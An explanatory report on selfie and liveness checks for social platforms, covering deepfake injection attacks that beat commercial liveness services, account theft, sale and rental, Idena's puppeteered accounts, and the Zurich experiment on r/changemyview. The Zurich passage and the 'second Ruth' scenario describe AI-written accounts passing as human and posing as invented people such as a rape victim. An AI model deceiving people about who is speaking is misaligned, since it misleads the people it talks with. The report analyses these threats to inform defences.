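Head movements had the highest AUC against tool B and nearly the highest against tool A, but the intervals around both gains include zero. Changing expression made little difference. This weakens the case for tests that ask people to smile or raise their eyebrows, although the study is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

Covering part of the face made detection worse against tool B. This was the only one of the eight changes whose 95% interval excludes zero, and with eight independent comparisons there would be about a one in three chance of at least one such result even if no gesture made any difference. Still, there is a plausible explanation. The team ran tool B with a feature that keeps objects in front of the face, such as hands, looking natural, but did not test the tool without it. A platform that chose its gestures because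 they exposed older tools would need to test them again on newer ones.

The attacks were also slower. The median time to meet the system's requirements was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 4.0 seconds with tool A and 3.6 seconds with tool B. Average response time alone separated attacks from genuine sessions with an AUC of 0.732. The time difference was largest when users had to cover part of the face, so timing partly made up for the weaker visual evidence against tool B. Much of the delay may be the time the computer takes to produce the swap, which faster hardware would reduce. A strict time limit would also reject genuine users who move slowly or have a poor connection.

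### Fakes in front of the camera and behind it

The Brno attacks were injection attacks, in which fake video replaces the camera's picture in the app. In a presentation attack, someone holds a photo, a screen or a mask up to a real camera. The camera records that object along with the fake face, so software can look for glare, a flat surface or the edge of a screen, but injected video contains none of these clues.

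In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta, director of the testing company CLR Labs, explains that attackers have more reason to bypass the camera and inject video because the best liveness systems easily recognize presentation attacks, such as a video shown on a screen.

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard behind many vendors' certificates, covers only presentation attacks, so a product can legitimately earn a certificate and still fail against injected deepfakes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing is Living?*, tested a leading German biometrics vendor's product, which had passed tests at two levels of the standard. Their deepfakes got past its passive test 84% of the time, and 82% of the time when the test also asked for movements.

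In October 2024, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) approved a specification on injection attacks, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099), for an initial three years. It defines types of injection attack and, as BSI's *Biometric data injection attack detection* outlines, gives guidance on detecting them and planning a test. Laboratories must also test the product on genuine users, according to ID Tech Wire's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks*. Otherwise, a product could get a perfect score by rejecting everyone.

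The specification leaves presentation attacks to the ISO standard, so a platform would want a product that has passed both. CEN also excludes any evaluation of how well a product implements its cryptography. An attacker might tamper with the app or its connection to the server, and preventing that takes ordinary software security as well as video analysis. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* reports that ISO has brought together its biometrics and information security experts to write an international version, starting from the European text.

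ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* page still lists that version, ISO/IEC 25456, as a working draft, and publication is due in 2027. It will probably give more weight to attacks that are harder to detect and block, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Commercial testing under the European specification is also expanding. iBeta, a biometrics testing laboratory, began offering it in June, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

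A European standard for identity proofing already requires independent injection tests under CEN/TS 18099, according to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues, 2026). That standard concerns trust services, such as those that issue certificates for electronic signatures, rather than social platforms that test selfies for their own purposes.

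### Checking the camera and the phone

A platform can also look for injection by checking where the video comes from. Many injection attacks use a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a camera. Virtual cameras also have legitimate uses, such as replacing the background in a video call, so finding one does not prove fraud.

*Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector built at Verigram, an identity verification company. The detector requests changes to camera settings such as picture height and frame rate, then measures how quickly and accurately the camera applies them. A physical camera usually needs a moment to adjust its hardware. The dataset had 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks, all from browsers. The camera's reported name identified the virtual camera software in only about a quarter of the attacks, so checking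 the name would not have been enough.

The detector's AUC was above 0.9, but a detector with a high AUC can still make too many errors to be useful in practice. With the threshold set to accept 10% of attacks, it rejected 14.6% of genuine users. Reducing attack acceptance to 1% meant rejecting 68.3% of genuine users, and reducing it to 0.1% meant rejecting 91.7%. The company says that training on a larger dataset gave noticeably better results.

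The company recommends using the detector as one layer among several, with a lenient threshold. If a platform combined the 10% setting with the Brno system and the two made independent errors, 0.28% of attacks would pass both tests, but the platform would reject about 24% of genuine users. It could reduce that figure by checking users with suspicious cameras more closely instead of rejecting them automatically.

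A virtual-camera detector does not address injection by other routes. It also cannot detect what a physical camera is filming. If someone plays a deepfake on a screen in front of a real webcam, the detector correctly identifies a physical camera, so the liveness test has to recognize the screen.

Device attestation lets a platform verify that its app is genuine and running on a recognized device, using a signed statement that the phone's security hardware helps produce. Some forms also show whether someone has modified the operating system. Attestation makes injection harder because an attacker often has to alter the phone or the app to replace the camera's picture. But an attacker can still film a screen with an unmodified phone, and an AI agent's owner can use one to pass the check honestly. Attestation also excludes some honest people, such as those who install their own operating system.

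Websites have less access to a visitor's hardware than apps do. Tom's Hardware reports that Cloudflare, Google, Mozilla and Microsoft have proposed replacing CAPTCHAs with cryptographic tokens, which would prove that a request comes from a legitimate client without revealing the user's identity. However, a client is software, and proving that it is legitimate does not prove that a human is using it.

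Rantahalvari and colleagues tried to detect attacks from the movement of the phone. Someone holding a phone for a selfie moves it slightly, and its motion sensors record this. A phone on a stand barely moves, and a program imitating a phone may produce no believable movement at all. The team collected 375 genuine recordings from 30 seated people, all using the same phone. One method rejected no genuine users but accepted 43.8% of simulated attacks. Another rejected 2.37% of genuine users and accepted 32% of the attacks. Both caught every attack in which the phone lay on a table or stood on a mount.

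The paper tested only 35 simulated attacks, none of which involved actual injection. It also acknowledges that an attacker could hold a compromised phone normally and replace only the camera's picture. The motion would then be real, so the method could not reject the attack.

Another clue is the faint pattern that tiny manufacturing flaws in a camera's sensor leave in every picture it takes. *Addressing deepfake issue in selfie-banking through camera-based authentication* (Mukherjee and Mohanty, 2025) proposes that a bank record this pattern when a customer signs up and check for it at each login. In a demonstration with three cameras, the deepfakes passed a simple liveness test but failed the pattern test. One scored 45.4, close to the passing threshold of 50.

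This could help a bank keep an impostor out of an existing customer's account. It is much less useful at sign-up on a social platform, because there is no earlier pattern to compare against. Daniel's operator is in effect the customer, and he can register any camera he likes.

### Commercial services under attack

Li and colleagues provide the broadest public evidence on how commercial liveness services perform against deepfakes, but it is now more than four years old. They tested six large Chinese vendors whose services other companies build into their apps. They made each fake using a single photograph of the victim and counted an attack as successful only if it got past the liveness test, the face match and any deepfake detector.

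On the passive video tests, the most effective deepfake method against each vendor succeeded at least 40% of the time, and more than 90% at one vendor. Tests that asked for movements did little better, and one vendor accepted 80% of the fakes.

Random spoken digits also added little security, largely because of how the vendors had built their tests. Most checked the sound and the face separately, so a video with the correct audio could pass even if the lips were saying something else. One vendor advertised lip reading but accepted a video in which the lips did not move. Another did compare lips with sound and stopped every fake with mismatched lips, but it remained vulnerable once the researchers matched the lips to the sound. Asking for more digits did not help.

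The passive tests also rejected genuine videos. One vendor accepted only 25% of them, while another accepted 97%. These videos came from a research collection, so people using a vendor's own app would probably have been accepted more often. At the strictest vendor, the deepfake detector passed only 37% of the genuine videos but about 60% of the fakes made with one method.

The researchers then tested four apps that used such services, including an airline's and a city government's. The apps had between 15 million and 330 million users or downloads. The researchers got past the face check in all four, using the accounts of consenting volunteers. Presentation attacks, by contrast, posed hardly any threat to the services, because the vendors had defended against the attacks that they expected and the standards covered.

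The vendors confirmed the findings, and one said it had joined a project on deepfake detection. Both liveness tests and face-swap tools have improved since, so the old success rates are a poor guide to today's.

More recent results for commercial products tend to come from the companies that sell them. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* reports that the company's Dynamic Liveness product blocked every injection attempt in 40 days of independent testing, with a false rejection rate of 1.3%. iProov says this earned the product a "High" rating under CEN/TS 18099. If the result is representative, a good commercial test can now stop injected video while rejecting far fewer genuine users than the Brno system, which turned away one in nine.

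A perfect record is stronger evidence when the attacks are more numerous and varied. Even if 300 independent attacks all fail, the true attack acceptance rate could still be 1%. The false rejection rate also varies between tests. According to Che, the same product had a rate of 0.14% in 2024 laboratory tests for an industry certificate, about a ninth of the later figure. The two tests may have used different settings, people or methods, so a buyer cannot simply choose the lower rate. Neither figure measures how well the selfie checks on X or Facebook perform, because that depends on the software and thresholds each platform uses.

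### Who gets turned away

An average false rejection rate can hide large differences between groups. Li and colleagues found that one vendor's liveness test accepted 78% of genuine videos of women but only 46% of genuine videos of men.

Liveness tests that require movement are a problem for people who cannot make the movement. Someone whose eyelids were damaged in an acid attack, for example, may be unable to blink on request. In 2025, the Supreme Court of India ordered alternatives to blink-based checks. Che also describes a survey of adults with facial differences by the campaign group Face Equality International. Of the respondents who had tried automated passport gates, 58% said the gates worked only sometimes, occasionally or never. Passport gates serve a different purpose from liveness tests on social media, but the cameras and software can fail the same people.

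Dynamic Liveness uses coloured light and doesn't require users to blink or turn their heads. That should make it easier for many people, but Che notes that the test's 2024 certificate gives no separate results for people with facial differences. An overall rate of 0.14% could include a much higher rate for a small group.

X offers more than one method, so a user who has trouble with the selfie video may be able to use Touch ID instead. Google keeps its visual and audio puzzles for people who cannot make the hand gestures, but bots can solve the visual puzzles too.

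## Account takeover and sale after verification

A selfie check that correctly identifies a user on Monday doesn't show who is using the account on Friday. Suppose this time that Ruth has no AI agent, writes all her own posts and earned her Facebook badge with a genuine selfie. A thief could still take the account, or she could sell it or rent it out. In each case the badge may well stay, since Babbs and Stewardson found no mention of re-verification in Meta's scheme.

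### What the platform still sees

After a theft, the platform sees a login from an unfamiliar device and perhaps an unfamiliar country, often followed by a new password or recovery address. It would see much the same if Ruth lost her phone on holiday and bought another. A complaint from her would help the platform tell a theft from a replaced phone, but victims can be slow to notice. The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* (2026) reports that Ben Gilbert, an economist at the Colorado School of Mines who rarely posts on Bluesky, learned that his account had published a fake news video only when a reporter contacted him.

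If Ruth sells her account, nobody complains. She gives the buyer her password and perhaps access to the email address the account is registered to. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) describes sellers advertising that the original email came with the account. A buyer who gets that email doesn't need to change the recovery address, which removes one warning sign. The platform may notice only a new device and a change in what the account posts about.

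A rental can leave even fewer traces, because the renter wants the account to look the same as before. AiSDR, a company that sells AI software for sales outreach, recommends renting LinkedIn profiles. Its *LinkedIn Account Rental Guide* tells customers to keep the name and photo they are given, and says that the rental companies manage the connection details that could otherwise lead to restrictions. To the platform, the account then appears to belong to the same person, who has a new job and sends a lot of messages.

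### How owners lose control

A thief who logs in as Ruth doesn't have to pass a personhood check, because she has already passed it. The security company Bitdefender lists password reuse among the most common causes of account compromise. When one site leaks a password, thieves try it on others. They also set up fake login pages, or persuade a phone company to move a victim's number to their SIM card so that they receive the victim's security codes.

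After a user logs in, the site gives her browser a small file, called a session cookie, that keeps her signed in. Anyone who steals a copy may be able to use the account without the password. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026), a security company's survey of sites that sell accounts, also mentions a phishing kit that stole Microsoft 365 session cookies despite multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code or a key.

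Account recovery is the third weak point, because it exists to admit people who can't log in. Meta used an AI-assisted support tool to help users who had lost access to Instagram. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that a bug in separate code kept the system from verifying that an email address belonged to the account, so it sent password reset links to strangers. They could then log in to any account that lacked two-factor authentication. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the hackers said the method failed on accounts with a second factor, and even a code sent by text message would probably have blocked it.

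The attacks began on 17 April 2026, and Meta discovered them 44 days later. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people as affected. SecurityWeek points out that the true total may be smaller, because some of the people who reset their passwords through the tool may have been the real owners.

### Why thieves want verified accounts

In October 2026, attackers got into Microsoft's X account, which has more than 13 million followers, and reposted content from an account promoting a cryptocurrency named after Clippy, the old Office paperclip. A second post appeared to apologize for the first, and Microsoft says it wrote neither. WFMD's *Why verified social media accounts can still lead you into a scam* (2026) argues that people lower their guard when they see a familiar name, logo and badge. Microsoft's badge identifies an organization and does not depend on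 a selfie, but a thief who took over Ruth's account would benefit from her badge in the same way. He would get a badge from a check he might have failed, along with the friends and years of ordinary posts that make the badge believable.

Hijackers can exploit an account owner's reputation even if the account has no verification badge. Starting in April 2026, a Russian influence campaign hijacked hundreds of Bluesky accounts belonging to journalists, professors and other people with some standing in their fields. Researchers at Clemson University linked the campaign to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company. Joseph Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue told reporters that hijacked accounts on X are usually random and obscure, according to The Star. Arab News' *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign* (2026) describes the use of authentic identities instead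 of fake accounts as a striking tactic. If personhood checks make fake accounts harder to create, more campaigns may turn to stealing real ones.

### Getting an account back with a selfie

The selfie match that Meta uses for account recovery can also help a victim of theft. When Meta suspects that someone has entered an account without permission, it may ask for a selfie to compare with the account's profile photos, including previous ones from Facebook. Users can decline the comparison. The older photos matter because a thief may have replaced the owner's current picture with his own. But if matching any one photo is enough, the thief's own picture would let him pass too.

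Google's selfie check, introduced in July 2026, requires the user to record a video of guided head movements in advance. If she later loses access, she records another, and Google compares the two. *Introducing selfie for sign-in* (Gronberg and Forszt, 2026) says that Google also uses other layers of security against fake photos and videos, but gives no error rates. According to Google's *Take, manage & use a selfie video*, nobody can add a video while locked out of an account or recovering it, which stops a thief from enrolling his own face at that point. A thief who is already signed in might be able to replace the owner's video, unless Google asks for further proof first.

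An enrolled video has several advantages over profile photos. It shows the face from several angles, so the software should be able to apply a stricter threshold without rejecting as many genuine users. It still works if the user changes their profile picture or shows only a cartoon, and a cartoon gives an attacker no face to copy. Meta's method, however, helps people who never prepared for a theft, as long as they have posted photos of themselves.

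Even if the enrolled video stays private, an attacker could use any public photos of Ruth to make a deepfake that matches either reference. The liveness test would then have to stop it. Notebookcheck's *Google account* notes that NIST advises against relying on biometrics alone.

Thieves may have fooled Meta's check in this way during the Instagram attacks. The Decoder repeats a claim by a site called The CyberSec Guru that attackers got past identity checks with AI-generated selfie videos based on the victims' public photos. iHLS gives a similar account, which it credits to Cybernews. Meta's letter describes only the failure to verify email addresses. The claim is plausible because Li and colleagues got past commercial liveness tests with fakes made from a single photograph. Nobody has published a count of such cases.

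A thief needs to defeat only one recovery method, so adding another can weaken a well-protected account. This may be why Google does not offer selfie recovery to members of its Advanced Protection Program, which is for people at high risk of attack. Notebookcheck calls the exclusion ironic, since these users need protection most, but also says they should avoid face recovery. It considers the selfie an improvement for ordinary users whose alternative is a code sent by text message.

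Selfie recovery may also discourage sales. If Ruth sells her account, she can still recover it with her face, so she could take the money and then report a theft. The buyer would have difficulty complaining to the platform, because it forbids the sale. Beluri and colleagues found that sellers on underground markets often disclaimed liability for problems such as lost credentials, so buyers already face this kind of risk. Renting reduces the risk, because an owner who expects another payment next month has a reason to cooperate.

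### The trade in farmed and aged accounts

Account farmers register accounts in bulk and let them age before selling them. Thieves also sell accounts, as do owners who no longer want theirs, and listings rarely show an account's origin. Between February and June 2024, Beluri and colleagues found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 public marketplaces. They could examine the profiles of 11,457, of which 669, or about 6%, were verified. Badges at the time often reflected a paid subscription or public prominence, so the owners of these accounts had not necessarily passed a face check. The study counted offers, so some of the accounts may never have sold.

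An account's age matters because platforms are more suspicious of new accounts. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) examined 2,432 labelled Twitter accounts. A detector that used only an account's history identified bots about as well as one that also used its text, and it still worked after the researchers rewrote the bots' tweets to resemble human writing. An AI can easily change its writing style but cannot give a new account a ten-year history, though its operator can buy an account that already has one.

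DomainTools found a shop that asked about twice as much for old X accounts as for new ones, and a Chinese-language site that offered TikTok accounts said to have passed China's real-name verification. These are sellers' claims, and DomainTools did not report testing the accounts. It also calls the sale of old Reddit accounts with high scores near-certain evidence of theft. That seems too strong, because people could also sell accounts they had built up for that purpose or no longer wanted.

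Platforms miss much of this trade. When Beluri and colleagues checked the 11,457 profiles, 19.7% were inactive. The share was 48% on TikTok and 46% on Instagram, but 19% on X, 6% on Facebook and 5% on YouTube. These figures overstate how many accounts the platforms removed, because they include accounts that owners had deleted or renamed. About a third of the profiles had published posts that the team classified as scams, though its broad definition included requests for likes and motivational greetings.

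### Stolen accounts and AI

Thieves have used stolen accounts to publish AI-generated material. 404 Media's *'Dogs Will Pass Away'* describes how hackers took over the Facebook page of Marley's Mutts, a Californian dog rescue with about 750,000 fans, and renamed it "Dogs Like Family". A page with that name, which had once belonged to a Florida dance studio, was soon full of AI-generated dogs. DiResta and Goldstein (2024), in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, studied more than 100 pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images, and found that some of the pages scammers ran were stolen.

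AI can also imitate the account's owner. Kaspersky's *SIMulated giveaway on Instagram* reports that thieves took over a Russian blogger's account through her phone number and then posted a deepfake of her announcing a $125,000 giveaway. One of the hijacked Bluesky accounts posted an AI-doctored video of a Canadian police official.

OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes an X account whose posts matched text that a covert operation had generated with ChatGPT. The account dates from 2014, when it had another name. It posted for three days and then went silent until mid-2024. OpenAI says this pattern is typical of compromised and repurposed accounts, but it did not establish that this one was stolen.

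None of these cases shows a thief taking over an account that had passed a personhood check and then letting AI run it. In the Facebook and Instagram cases, people may have chosen every post and used AI only to make the pictures. People also directed the campaign that included the Bluesky hijackings. Meta's total of 20,225 covers takeovers in general and does not show how many of the accounts had badges or what the thieves did with them. The AI in that incident was the support tool. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents and company disclosures, reports that some of the stolen accounts carried pro-Iranian messages or appeared for sale. There is no public count of verified accounts that thieves handed over to AI.

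The evidence is better for rentals. Indicator's *ID-Verified Hot Chicks* investigated Inmailers, a company that uses AI, automation and rented LinkedIn profiles to send up to 10,000 sales messages a month for a client. Its co-founder described the profiles as ID-verified accounts of attractive women, and Indicator found more than half a dozen companies offering similar services. It is unclear how much of the writing Inmailers leaves to AI. The link to AI is clearer in AiSDR's guide, which explains how to connect a rented profile directly to the company's AI sales software. At least one of the rental companies the guide recommends offers ID-verified profiles, although the guide also tells customers to expect fictional employees with AI-generated photos.

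### Which defences catch theft, sale and rental

Repeating a check catches a thief only if the platform compares him with the person who passed before, because he could pass a liveness test or unlock a phone as himself. The table covers the case where the platform still has Ruth's original selfie, its embedding or her older photos, and the thief cannot produce a convincing deepfake of her.

| Defence | Theft | Sale | Rental |
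|---|---|---|---|
| Face check at random times | Yes, but often too late | Only if the seller won't return | Only if the owner won't cooperate |
| Face check after a new device | Usually | Only if the seller won't return | Rarely |
| Face check after a new name or photo | Only if the thief changes them | Only if the buyer changes them and the seller won't return | Rarely |
| Device-bound key | Stops most password theft | No | No |
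| Removal of the badge after a suspicious change | Reduces the thief's gain | Until the seller passes again | Rarely |

Random checks catch stolen accounts slowly. If a platform rechecked 5% of its verified accounts each month, a thief who could not pass would keep an account for 20 months on average, and one who needed it for a single day would face a check about once in 600 thefts. With a million verified accounts and a false rejection rate of 2%, the platform would also reject about 1,000 genuine users every month. Random checks are better suited to finding sold accounts whose original owners are no longer willing or available to pass a check for the buyer.

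A check is more useful after a login from a new device. *A Survey of Social Cybersecurity* (2025) recommends immediate verification after a login from an unfamiliar device or place. DomainTools suggests requiring stronger proof when a new region, device and recovery email appear together, which would spare most people who have only bought a new phone. To stop a hijacker who needs only one post, the platform has to run the check before that post appears. A platform that looks only at new logins may also miss a stolen session.

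Checking again after an account changes its name or photo would help in cases like "Dogs Like Family", where the thieves wanted the audience and discarded the identity. It would not have helped on Bluesky, where the hijackers wanted to use the owners' names. Platforms could also look for changes in an account's behavior, a signal that *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) examines. DomainTools recommends flagging accounts that suddenly become very active after a long silence. That might have caught the X account in OpenAI's case, but it could also flag Ruth if she came back to Facebook after a year away.

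Device-bound keys address theft more directly. The secret stays in the hardware of Ruth's phone, so a thief in another country cannot log in with her password alone or trick her into typing the secret on a fake page. Google notes that a password manager can sync passkeys across a user's devices, so not every passkey is device-bound. A key checked only at login does not stop someone who has stolen a session, but a platform can require it again before important changes. Google Ads has required a passkey for certain sensitive actions since July 2026. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads To Require Passkey For Certain Sensitive Actions After July 15* (2026) attributes this requirement to a probable rise in hijackings. Account recovery has to be equally strict, or a thief can get in by claiming to have lost the key. These measures do not prevent a sale, because Ruth can register the buyer's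 phone or hand over her own.

Users can still use their accounts without the badge, so removing it by mistake harms an honest user less than a mistaken suspension would. A platform could therefore hide the badge after any new login and restore it once the user passes a face check. But a thief could still message Ruth's friends, who trust her name more than her badge. When the danger is greater, platforms can block access to the account. Bluesky suspended some hijacked accounts until their owners came forward, and Meta required everyone potentially affected by the Instagram attacks to authenticate again before using their accounts.

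An account's owner can defeat every face check in the table by returning to take it. LinkedRent, a rental service, advertises on the review site G2 that its LinkedIn profiles can pass ID verification and that its staff help customers when ID checks appear. The company gives no success rate there, but it presents repeat checks as a routine part of the service.

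## Real people who lend their faces or run AI agents

Even a perfect liveness test should accept the owner of a rented profile who comes back to pass a face check, because she is in front of the camera. The same is true of someone who hands her account to an AI agent. These people differ in how much of the account they still run, which a selfie doesn't measure.

### How much the person still does

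Ruth could earn her badge honestly and then do any of three things. She could ask a chatbot to draft a reply about the bypass, delete half of it, add a near miss she saw at the junction and post the result. She could let an agent draft 400 replies overnight and spend 20 minutes approving them over breakfast, which gives her three seconds for each reply, enough to read about a dozen words. Or she could never open the app again after passing the selfie check, perhaps because somebody paid her for her face.

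The first Ruth runs her account and the third doesn't. The second is harder to classify. She approved every reply the account posted, but the agent chose whom to answer and what to argue, and she could only reject or rewrite its drafts. How often she does so seems a fair test of whether she runs the account. If she rejects 100 of 400 replies and rewrites 50 more, her judgement shapes what the account does, but if she approves all 400, readers see exactly what the agent would have posted without her review.

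A platform could hardly apply this test. It sees the 400 posts sent from a verified user's phone, but it may not see the drafts she rejected, because those can stay in the agent's app.

### When the account starts to deceive

The second Ruth might compare herself to a politician who reads out a speechwriter's text. Audiences know that speechwriters exist and hold the politician to the words anyway. On this view, a post is deceptive when nobody takes responsibility for it, so she is honest as long as she stands by all 400 replies. But she can promise to stand by replies she has never read. A stranger who spends an evening arguing with her account also wrongly believes he has her attention.

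Whether AI-written text misleads people also depends on what they expect. The Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people invite others to change their minds, bans AI-generated comments, so even an AI draft that a person has lightly edited could mislead readers there. Commenters on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) disagreed about whether it should matter who wrote a comment. One wrote that changing your mind online depends on feeling that you are talking to a person. Another replied that only the words have an effect, and that everyone on Reddit uses a pseudonym anyway.

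A moderator of the forum objected to AI accounts there for a narrower reason, that they lied about who was speaking. By that standard, Ruth's agent deceives people if it claims to cycle along the bypass every day when Ruth doesn't own a bicycle, but not if it argues only from traffic figures.

Who makes an account's choices still seems to be the best test of whether it passes as human. An unlabelled agent can say nothing false and still lead people to confide in software. Lying about who is speaking is a separate wrong, which people also commit without AI. Readers' expectations matter most in choosing a remedy, because a clear label can change them.

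### Idena's verified accounts

The most detailed measurements of puppeteering come from outside social media. In *Compressed to 0*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman studied Idena, a blockchain (a shared public ledger) launched in August 2019. Its founders wanted each person to have one account, one vote and an equal share of the rewards, which Idena paid in its own digital tokens.

To get a verified account, people had to solve puzzles in sessions held at the same time worldwide. Each puzzle was a set of pictures that told a sensible story in one order and made no sense in another, and participants had two minutes to solve six. Because everyone took the test at once, one person could not easily take it for several accounts. The authors estimate, from anecdotes, that unusually quick people might manage two accounts, or very rarely three.

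The sessions recurred every one to three weeks, and an account that kept missing or failing them lost its verified status. Idena also locked 20% of each account's earnings as a stake, and withdrawing it ended the account's verified status. This made accounts hard to sell, because a seller who kept a copy of the secret key could take the buyer's money, withdraw the stake and leave the buyer with a worthless account. The risk grew with the account's age because the stake grew too. An account that had earned $14 in each of 20 rounds would have $56 locked up, if the token held its value.

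According to the study, until May 2022 bots failed to create accounts, and the stake discouraged people from selling them. But operators found that they could recruit people to take part in the sessions and keep control of the accounts themselves. Some gave recruits altered software that hid the secret key from them. The stake could not deter these operators, because there was no seller who might reclaim it.

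In December 2020, a Russian operator told the Idena team about a "human pool" of more than 500 paid participants. Idena tried to alert such people by putting watermarks on the puzzle screens, with little effect. Then, in March 2021, it let accounts join a pool openly. Suppose a pool has *a* accounts, each earning *c* from the puzzle sessions and *m* from helping to run the ledger. The operator spends *t* on each person's time and *n* on each computer connected to the network. The operator's profit changed as follows:

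before: a(c + m − t − n)

after: a(c + m − t) − n

A pool of 500 accounts now needed only one connected computer instead of 500, but the whole pool got a single vote. The change made pools more visible and more profitable. Pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network in June 2021 to 61% in May 2022, while accounts outside any pool fell from 62% to 27%.

By then, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of all accounts, or roughly 6,000, and about 48% of the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of accounts and 24% of the rewards. The authors put the reward at $2 to $14 per account for each round, which took a participant half an hour at most. Nobody knows how much of that the operators passed on to participants, or whether they all paid. An Egyptian operator posted footage of children taking part, and the authors could not tell whether anyone paid the children or they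 thought it was a game.

### How the authors inferred control

Idena's ledger records every transaction but not who holds an account's key, so researchers checked by hand all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts for signs that one party was operating each pool's accounts. In every pool, different accounts joined or closed at the same moment or one right after another. When accounts closed, their stakes went to the operator. In nearly all the pools, the operator also collected rewards that accounts had earned before they joined, when the operator had done nothing for them.

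The authors then treated pools that had sent money to each other as one entity, which reduced 31 pools to 23 entities. This step could merge two operators who only traded with each other, or count one operator as several if they kept their pools separate. The count of 23 is therefore less certain than the 40%. The 40% may itself be too low. The authors did not check for shared keys in another 84 pools, which had 15 to 100 accounts each and together held 21.5% of the network.

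A more innocent explanation is that participants may have understood the system and shared their keys for convenience, as investors leave shares with a broker. The ledger would look the same. The authors reply that nobody needed to share a key after March 2021, since accounts could join a pool without doing so. They also found no advertisements for a key-holding service, no lawsuits and no complaints from dissatisfied customers. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, because someone who earns a few dollars for solving puzzles may never visit a blockchain project's forum. Better evidence comes from two operators, who controlled about 14% of accounts between them and admitted that they paid people to sit the sessions.

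The evidence that operators held the keys is stronger than the evidence that participants didn't know what they were giving up. A social platform would have a problem whether or not participants knew, because one party would be operating hundreds of accounts that different people had verified.

Two of the three authors have a financial interest in the project. Nikulin founded Idena and holds its tokens, and Berman, an executive at RadicalxChange, also holds them. Ohlhaver holds none and took no payment for the paper. The main finding reflects badly on Idena's original design, so Nikulin had little reason to invent it, though it also helps to justify the design that replaced it. The claim that no bots got through deserves more suspicion because it makes the puzzles look effective. Anyone can recheck the transactions on the public ledger, but the authors received the operators' private messages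 through the Idena team.

### What carries over to social platforms

The 40% figure doesn't apply to social platforms. Idena paid accounts for passing the puzzle sessions and helping to run the ledger, so an operator with 500 accounts could collect rewards on all of them without deceiving anyone outside the network. A Facebook badge pays nothing by itself, so an operator has to earn money from the account, for instance through scams or sales messages, or want it for political reasons. Fewer people will bother, but those who do will use their accounts to talk to the public.

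Idena's participants had to prove themselves every few weeks, far more often than any large social platform is likely to demand, and operators kept their arrangements with them because the participants kept turning up. On a platform that checks people once, an operator needs each person for only a few minutes. The Idena study also argues that puppeteering appears after a system has made account sales difficult, so a market in sold accounts may be a sign that the defences are still weak. LinkedIn account rentals already look like the puppeteering stage.

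Face checks could make puppeteering harder if the platform compares each new selfie with the original, because the same person then has to come back. Idena's puzzles tested only whether a person was present, so an operator could replace a recruit who quit. Needing the same person gives the recruit bargaining power, and letting people recover accounts with a selfie would add to it. Most of Idena's recruits had no such power over their operators, and participants rarely took an account for themselves.

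Detection would be harder for a platform, though, because it usually can't see who pays whom, while the researchers could follow payments between operators and accounts. Before March 2021, each account in a pool also ran from its own internet address to look like an independent user. The researchers expect operators to disguise their transactions better once getting caught has consequences.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

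A University of Zurich team came closer to the social-media case when it ran the 13 AI accounts on r/changemyview that prompted Reddit's rethink about human users. The team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how AI did nearly everything. One model chose posts that it could answer without recent knowledge. For some posts, a model then guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. Other models wrote 16 possible replies to each chosen post, and another picked the winner in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account then published it.

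Between November 2024 and March 2025, the accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments in total. Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. AI comments earned one 17% of the time when the models had only the post, 18% when they also had the guesses about the poster, and 9% when a model trained on earlier winning comments wrote the reply. Human comments earned one about 3% of the time.

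The comparison with people is less reliable than the comparison among the three kinds of AI reply, because the team assigned posts at random among those three but not between AI and human commenters. It also dropped more than half the posts because users had since deleted them, leaving 478. The team reports that no user said they suspected AI had written the comments. Even if a few had unspoken doubts, the accounts passed as human for four months in a forum full of people looking for flaws in arguments.

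A researcher reviewed every comment before it appeared. In a statement that Retraction Watch reproduced, the team said that it wrote none of the comments and was checking that they were not harmful. The reviewers evidently didn't consider invented identities harmful, because they approved comments from accounts that posed as a rape victim, a counsellor specializing in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Simon Willison, a software developer, picked out another comment whose supposed author described his politics and his Hispanic wife.

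The experiment is a real example of the second Ruth's arrangement, except that the reviewers read more carefully. A human approved every message, but software chose what to argue, and the lives described were invented. Human approval shows only that a message met the reviewer's standard.

A selfie check would have changed little. A researcher could have recorded a genuine video, and the liveness test would have correctly accepted it. Reddit users don't need a photo of themselves on their profiles, so the platform would usually have nothing to compare the video with. A white researcher could have passed the check as himself and then posted as a Black man. Reddit also plans to challenge only accounts that look suspicious, and these accounts apparently didn't look suspicious.

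A search for duplicate faces would have been more of an obstacle, because the team would have needed 13 people willing to show their faces. A university department could probably find them. But asking a student to verify an account that will be used to pose as a rape victim makes the deception hard to ignore, and somebody might have refused. The check's main benefit here might have been that the team would have had to ask people to take part.

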